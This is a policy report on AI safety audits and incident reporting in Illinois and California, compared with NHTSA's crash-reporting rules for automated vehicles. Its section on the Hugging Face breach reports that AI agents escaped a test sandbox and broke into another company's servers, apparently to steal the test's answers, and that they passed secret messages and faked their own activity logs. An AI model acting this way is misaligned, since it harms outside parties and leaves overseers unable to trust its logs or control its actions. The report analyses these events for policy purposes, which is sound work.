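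Timing probably helped too. By the spring of 2026, California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and New York had passed a similar law that was not yet in force, so Illinois was adding a check on work developers had to do anyway. Anthropic had also just restricted the release of Mythos because of its hacking abilities, which made legislators' worries about catastrophic risk easier to defend. These factors may not be enough elsewhere. A Michigan bill contains a similar duty, but CSIS doesn't consider the bill close to passing and thinks legislators might still remove or soften the duty.

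The Illinois act lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state's if the state decides that the federal one is at least as strict, including on independent audits. No federal law currently requires such audits, so this option won't be much use unless Congress acts.

### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

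A registered auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are participating in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterward therefore has a reason to be lenient. The general independence rule might still cover an auditor who has just left the developer, but the agency would have to argue that it applies.

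The second law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI systems and models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, which analysed a version of the bill from before the last amendments, describes these organisations as auditors that the state has designated as having demonstrated expertise. They must have appropriate expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state will also convene working groups to identify safety standards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

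Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment group that supported both bills, calls them complementary. Together they could produce a recognised profession with a list of members and some agreed methods. But California's frontier law doesn't require an audit, so the state has created a supply of auditors without demand for them. Illinois requires audits but hasn't created a supply of auditors. Its first audits will take place in 2028, before the deadline for California's registry, and it doesn't require auditors to register in California.

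Running the registry might also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay:

$5 million ÷ 50 = $100,000 a year

A large accounting firm could afford that, but a five-person group of AI specialists might not be able to. The state could charge small auditors less or pay part of the cost.

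### Can private auditors do the job?

Some opponents of mandatory audits doubt that there are enough qualified auditors. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. Either kind of firm might struggle alone, because accountants seldom understand frontier models and the specialists often don't know how to check internal controls. The Illinois act allows for this by accepting an auditor that hires outside experts on contract.

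The shortage matters less for frontier developers than for employers in New York. CSIS cites a May 2026 Epoch AI count of only three models above 10^26 operations, built by two companies. Even if several more developers are covered by 2028, Illinois would need perhaps ten audits a year. It is harder to find experts who have no ties to any of the companies, a problem the EU also faces when it appoints evaluators.

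Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find adequate experts. The second exception is a realistic response to a shortage of experts, but it gives companies a reason not to search hard. Illinois has no such exception, so a shortage there is more likely to lead to weak audits than to missing ones.

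TechNet objected mainly that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted standard yet exists for auditing the safety of a frontier model. New York City had a similar problem even though its rules gave auditors a formula. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules left the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit could also leave out data from certain periods if it disclosed the choice.

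The objection is weaker against a compliance audit than against an audit of whether a model is safe. An auditor doesn't need a national standard to check whether a company ran a test it promised to run, but the promise has to be precise. A commitment to "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to audit, though easy to comply with. The risk of a penalty for breaking its own framework gives a developer another reason to keep it vague. Common standards would help, and California's working groups may produce some.

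The most serious difficulty is that the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and can choose another one the next year. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor still knows that a harsh report may lose it a client. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution which found that both regulated companies and the auditors they hired reported false data. Illinois also penalizes only developers, so an auditor that approves a bad company mainly risks its reputation.

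Supporters can reply that the alternative is usually no outside check. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led work on the EU Code's rules for reducing technical risks, says companies should not "grade their own homework". Government testers such as CAISI don't depend on a developer's fees, but they test what models can do, so they wouldn't discover that a company had ignored its own safety framework.

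New York City's experience also suggests that companies' control over publication was a bigger weakness than the auditors. Auditors say they reported bad results to their clients, who then kept them private. Auditors have an interest in saying this, but it fits the missing reports and the nearly perfect scores. Illinois has partly fixed this problem by making developers send their audits to the state. It could also assign the auditors itself and pay them from the fees it already plans to collect from developers. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't replace an auditor whose findings they disliked.

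## Incident reports to the state of California

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents to the state under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called S.B. 53. The law doesn't require outside audits, so the state depends on developers to report their own failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's servers during testing, and state officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it.

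### What developers must report

S.B. 53 applies to frontier developers. Like the Illinois act, it sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the two groups different duties:

| Duty | All frontier developers | Large ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | ✓ | |
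| Publish basic facts about each new model | ✓ | |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | | ✓ |
| Publish a summary of each new model's risk assessments | | ✓ |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | | ✓ |

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

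The act requires the report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain how it found the problem, how long that took or what it has done since. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but isn't required to, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires updates at least every four weeks.

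Large developers must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that a duty to report assessments can backfire if the law sets no minimum standard for them, because a company that assesses less has less to report.

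The public sees none of these reports. S.B. 53 exempts them from public records requests, though OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Even those copies may omit details that a company calls trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) explained. The act gives no similar permission for the internal-use summaries. From January 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

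The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Smaller frontier developers apparently face no such penalty. They could include a well-funded start-up, which could afford a training run above the compute threshold long before it had $500 million in revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days S.B. 53 allows. Arnold and Llerena found that it defines such an incident exactly as S.B. 53 does, and so does the Illinois act. New York will therefore learn of the same few incidents sooner. Even if the act had been in force, the shorter deadline wouldn't have helped with the Hugging Face breach, because it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report it at all.

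### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The attacker took more than 17,000 actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

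OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent hacking turned off. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's answers.

In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, and they could not say what OpenAI knew or when.

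### Why the breach was not reportable

S.B. 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm.

Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so this category didn't apply, and it wouldn't have applied even if an intruder had copied the weights of OpenAI's best model.

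Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but the damage was far below the required scale.

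Loss of control over a model is a separate category of incident, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents for a time, but nobody was hurt.

The remaining category is deception, which doesn't require harm. It covers only cases where a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

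In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later described faked logs, which make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive.

The condition about evaluations was probably met as well. The act excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. KQED writes that the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that overstates the exclusion.

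Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. Getting better at hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and this breach caused limited financial damage. On the other hand, hundreds of agents secretly working together against an outside company is about as strong a warning as a developer could get before a catastrophe. The state could reasonably have argued that OpenAI had to report the breach, but OpenAI's lawyers could also reasonably have advised that it didn't have to.

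The state didn't make that case. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. OES doesn't appear to have changed its position since. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has instead blamed the act's compute threshold, which would mean the models had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

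A report would have given the state little new information anyway, because OpenAI had already published the basic facts on 21 July. If OpenAI discovered its role that day, a report to OES would have been due 15 days later, on 5 August.

Mandatory reports matter more when a company hasn't disclosed an incident itself. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI hadn't disclosed it, and Mission Local reports that S.B. 53 didn't cover it.

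### What the attorney general did instead

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, then sued the company on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents".

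Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Neither news report mentions a claim under S.B. 53.

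A subpoena can demand internal messages and test records, far more than the few facts in an incident report, but it is slow. Bonta served his more than a month after the breach became public, and in November his office was still complaining that OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office said it therefore didn't know the full scope of the problem.

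Other states have started their own inquiries. Alabama has demanded the names of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The names could lead investigators to useful witnesses, but employees who expect to be named may be less willing to put a concern in writing.

### Proposals for wider reporting

To address opponents' concerns, legislators limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). For the same reason, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will instead send the legislature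 recommended changes every year from 2027.

Arnold and Llerena object that the current definition is circular, because a company must know that an incident involved deception and increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, yet officials often need a report to find that out. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. Companies would have to report any deception or loss of control, but also events that involved neither. The requirement would also focus more on unreleased models.

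The likely objection is that testers often see unexpected behaviour, so OES could receive many trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena would limit the work by keeping most reports short and letting companies submit some of them periodically, in anonymised batches. They would require longer reports only for a narrower group of serious incidents. They also want the agency to have the power to write detailed rules and investigate, because officials often won't know what to ask until after an incident. OES can review a report under S.B. 53, but the act gives it no express power to demand more information.

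Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the law in September. He asked for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His four expert advisers published their recommendations on 18 November. They recommend widening the definition of an incident and shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also recommend mandatory independent testing and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. The legislature had dropped protection for contractors from S.B. 53 the year before. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI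 Safety Standards* (2026).

Arnold and Llerena are less concerned about speed. They think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have a longer deadline so that staff can concentrate on containing the damage. Where a quick report would interfere with that work, they suggest a simple notice first and a full report once the problem is under control. This would also make a 48-hour deadline workable, provided the first notice can be brief.

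None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote S.B. 53, is leaving for Congress, where he has pledged to introduce an AI safety bill.

### The missing risk tiers

S.B. 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would assign the model to one of three tiers and take the precautions set for that tier.

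The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and published the results. The company calls the framework the foundation of its safety work and says the newer document explains how its practices meet specific legal requirements.

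This defence is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI published a rating of "critical" for Astra's hacking ability under the older framework. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess. S.B. 53 requires a company to publish a summary of the assessments it carries out under its framework, along with the results. OpenAI should therefore probably have published a tier for loss of control if it assigned one, and it seems to have broken its own framework if it didn't.

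Even if the allegation is correct, the penalty might be small. It depends partly on whether a court counts each model or each missing tier as a violation:

3 models × $1 million = $3 million

3 models × 4 tiers × $1 million = $12 million

The higher figure would be 2.4 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and OpenAI earns far more than that.

Bonta's office doesn't appear to have taken any action over the missing tiers. The Midas Project had made a separate allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread its Preparedness Framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model with high hacking ability could also operate on its own for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do so.

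The Midas Project campaigns against much of what OpenAI does, but anyone can check this allegation by looking at whether OpenAI published the tiers.

### The incentive to promise less

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are". The act lists topics that a company's framework must cover, but sets no standard for what the company must promise on each.

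Suppose one developer promises to assign every model a tier for each of four risks, while another promises to "assess severe risks appropriately". Both run the same tests and publish the same results without assigning tiers. Only the first has broken its framework and could be fined, even though the second was no more careful. A lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to remove the tiers, which S.B. 53 would allow as long as the company published the new version within 30 days and gave a reason for the change.

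A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. On its website, OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as focused on specific regulatory obligations, while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If a court agreed that only the first document counts as the framework under S.B. 53, OpenAI could drop the additional practices without breaching that framework. The act would still ban the company from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

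There is some evidence that companies are promising less. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute review that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if a model came close to certain danger levels. That doesn't show that S.B. 53 was responsible, because commercial competition also gives companies a reason to promise less. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires signatories to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, so they can't make their frameworks entirely vague.

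Supporters of the act see the freedom to choose as an advantage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that S.B. 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. This should produce evidence for better rules later. However, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) pointed out that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The allegation about the risk tiers fits that description, since it came from a nonprofit that had compared OpenAI's published documents.

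A state standard for what every framework must contain would remove much of the incentive to leave out the hard parts, because companies could no longer reduce their legal risk that way. Newsom's advisers recommend that the state set such a standard. Companies would still have a reason to promise no more than the standard requires.

### How the companies' positions changed

OpenAI and Meta opposed S.B. 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, while Elon Musk supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Wiener now believes S.B. 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

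The companies were also divided over S.B. 53. Anthropic supported it. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it at first, then quietly accepted it, according to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way*. Much of the public opposition came from business groups. The Chamber of Progress, a technology association, complained that developers would have to spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of actual harms.

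A sheriff delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the groups behind S.B. 53. Calvin said it demanded his communications about the bill with legislators and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its lawsuit against Musk, which Calvin called a pretext for intimidating critics. The lawsuit does seem to be a poor explanation for requesting messages about an AI safety bill.

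By June 2026 OpenAI's position had moved much closer to that of the bill's supporters. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's plan for federal legislation proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national standard. In August, after the breach, OpenAI called for strengthening S.B. 53 itself.

The federal plan came before the breach, so the breach can't explain all of this change. By June, S.B. 53 had been in force for five months and had required little that OpenAI wasn't already doing. A national version would also have spared the company from following different rules in different states. The breach gave OpenAI another reason to support a stronger law, because the company was under investigation and needed to show that it took the problem seriously.

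OpenAI's support would mean most if it extended to incidents the company would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI had already published an account of the Hugging Face breach, so a duty to report similar events would demand little of it. A duty that also covered the hijacked German website would have forced the company to disclose something it had not made public.

Anthropic has been more consistent. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the November recommendations on the company's behalf. He had helped write the Carnegie report on how to implement S.B. 53 before he joined Anthropic.

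### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could end state reporting duties by passing a law that overrides them (pre-emption). In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but it failed in July. In November, supporters tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta and 35 other attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the attempt, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. The final bill did not include pre-emption.

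In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force it created has to persuade a court that a law is invalid. S.B. 53 was still in force in early December 2026, and California's leaders were planning to extend it.

The threat from Congress has also weakened, since the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place. Like the Illinois act, S.B. 53 lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if the state approves that rule. The federal rule wouldn't have to make developers send incident reports to California, so the state could lose direct access to the information.

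### Lawsuits against compelled disclosure

Developers can also challenge a disclosure law in court. On 29 December 2025, Musk's company xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta over A.B. 2013, a separate state law that requires generative AI developers to publish information about their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that it was unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It asked a federal court to block enforcement of the law, which was due to take effect three days later. The suit doesn't challenge S.B. 53, so a victory for xAI wouldn't by itself end the duty to report incidents.

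The argument about trade secrets would also be harder to make against S.B. 53. The company objects to A.B. 2013 on the ground that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Incident reports under S.B. 53 go to the state in confidence, and a company can remove trade secrets from its framework and model reports before publishing them. These protections also limit what the public can learn from S.B. 53.

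## Crash reports from automated vehicles in the United States

Companies that build or run automated vehicles in the United States have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, since the summer of 2021. NHTSA imposed this duty through Standing General Order 2021-01 to get the information it needed as the technology developed. The order has produced thousands of reports, most of them at least partly public, and has led to investigations, recalls and one criminal case. By comparison, California's duty to report frontier-model incidents is less than a year old, and its reports are confidential.

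### Who must report, and when

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it and serves with a copy. It named 108 in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia and Bosch. The order doesn't require reports from car owners or from start-ups that NHTSA hasn't yet named.

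The order covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay attention throughout. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least under some conditions.

The rules in force in late 2026 come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A crash on a public road can be reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system handed control back just before impact, which the company would otherwise not have to report. It also counts as a crash if an automated vehicle hits nothing itself but causes another car to crash, for example by braking suddenly and making that car swerve into a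 wall.

The deadline depends on the result of the crash and the type of system:

| Result | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage of more than about $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
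| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

These deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts. It must send an update if it learns something materially new, but it doesn't have to seek out new information. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

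### What the public can see

Every company uses the same web form, which covers the vehicle, the road, what the vehicle hit and any injuries, and includes a written account of the crash. NHTSA publishes the answers each month as spreadsheets, after removing personal information and the exact date.

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the written account. These are the fields that would most help an outsider work out what went wrong. NHTSA's staff can still read them. According to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel rules on a properly filed request.

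### The June 2025 amendment

One of Donald Trump's transition teams recommended scrapping the order, according to a Reuters report cited in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). His administration kept the order but relaxed it.

Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report some of the worst crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed. They also don't have to report most crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi and does little damage. If a crash involves several covered companies, usually only one has to report it. Companies no longer have to send scheduled updates when they have nothing new to add.

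In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. The new total is about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies the agency expects to cover. NHTSA gave up little useful information for most of this reduction, since it says that minor collisions seldom help it find defects.

NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report even if they had no crashes, which may have been a mistake. A company that hides a crash no longer has to make a false statement. It can stay silent, as employers can under New York City's hiring law. Consumer Reports complained that the amendment did not meaningfully address under-reporting.

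In May 2026 NHTSA considered 14 public comments on the order and decided to leave it unchanged. The current version lasts until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to withdraw.

### Reported crashes by company

No single up-to-date comparison covers every company. The totals below come from The Verge Today, which reposts news articles; Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026); AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*; Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*; the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026); and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Waymo's nationwide figure is calculated from its crash rate and mileage.

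| Company | What the figure covers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | All reports, 2021 to August 2025 | More than 2,300 |
| Tesla | Driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployment, January to September 2026 | 950 |
| Tesla | Robotaxis, June 2025 to autumn 2026 | 43 |
| Waymo | Nationwide, to early 2026 | About 1,300 |
| Waymo | Los Angeles County, January 2024 to early October 2026 | 474 |
| Avride | Crashes NHTSA had identified by May 2026 | 16 |

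These totals can't be used to rank the companies by safety. The order doesn't require a company to report how many vehicles it has or how far they drive, so a large fleet will look worse than a small one that is equally safe. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company also put many more cars on the road.

Companies also differ in how they learn of crashes. Some cars automatically send data to the manufacturer when an airbag goes off. Makers of other cars may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that driver assistance was on. The Verge Today reports that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal crashes reported by August 2025. Tesla has many cars using driver assistance, but it also collects far more data from them than many carmakers do. A carmaker that never hears of its crashes will appear to have a better safety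 record, and the order gives it no reason to install better crash-reporting equipment.

### A worked example

Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes by February 2026. The news site Electrek used Tesla's figures to estimate that its robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles, according to Dagens. Waymo had about one crash per 98,000 miles over 127 million miles:

Waymo: 127,000,000 ÷ 98,000 ≈ 1,300 crashes

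Waymo's rate: 1,300 ÷ 127 ≈ 10 crashes per million miles

Tesla's rate: 14 ÷ 0.8 = 17.5 crashes per million miles

Waymo had more than 90 times as many crashes, but its rate was over 40 per cent lower.

Tesla's rate is uncertain because it is based on few crashes. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had about eight crashes on average in 800,000 miles, and it would have had 14 or more by chance about one time in 25. The two companies also drove in different cities and conditions. But some differences favoured Tesla. Its cars had safety monitors who could step in, and much of Waymo's driving took place before the 2025 amendment, when companies had to report more minor crashes.

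Tesla reported 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide. Dividing its 43 crashes by that distance would give a misleading crash rate, because the crashes include some from 2025 and some with safety monitors on board, and the mileage excludes both.

Comparisons with human drivers are even easier to get wrong. Dagens reports that Tesla's robotaxis crash about four times as often as human drivers, who have a minor crash every 229,000 miles by Tesla's estimate. Measured against the same estimate, Waymo's cars would crash more than twice as often as human drivers. Yet Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Both figures could be right, because robotaxi companies must report many small bumps that human drivers never report.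 A fair comparison has to use crashes of the same severity on similar roads.

### Cruise's incomplete reports

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had not detected that she was underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

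Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, due one day and ten days after the crash, left out the dragging. Cruise staff also met federal, state and city officials on 3 October. They tried to show a video of the whole crash, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and they didn't tell the officials about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the meetings.

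California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, learned of the dragging from another government agency. Four authorities eventually penalised Cruise:

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended the permits for cars with nobody at the wheel |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
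| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer supervision |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine |

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead them. But in its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise kept to the agreement.

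The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did Cruise much more harm. The suspension still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver but ended its driverless service in San Francisco. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise had not recovered its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

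The crash itself caused some of this damage, since the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise partly because it concluded that the cars were unsafe. The other ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, although a complete first report would have needed only a few more sentences.

### Tesla's confidential crash descriptions

Tesla regularly asked NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential. In early 2026 it was the only robotaxi company that consistently did so, according to Electrek's analysis in Dagens. The public could see that a Tesla robotaxi had hit a fixed object, for example, but not how the crash happened.

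Descriptions of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, made public in May 2026, showed that at least two cars had crashed while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence, and the other hit a barricade at a construction site. Without these descriptions, the data could mislead safety researchers about the automation's role in the crashes. A competitor would probably learn little from such details.

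Tesla still withholds descriptions of its driver-assistance crashes. In September 2026, a Cybercab test vehicle with a human driver hit a car on a Philadelphia highway at 53 miles per hour. AutoGuide reports that Tesla redacted the accounts of this crash and three other Cybercab crashes that month, so the public filings don't show who was at fault.

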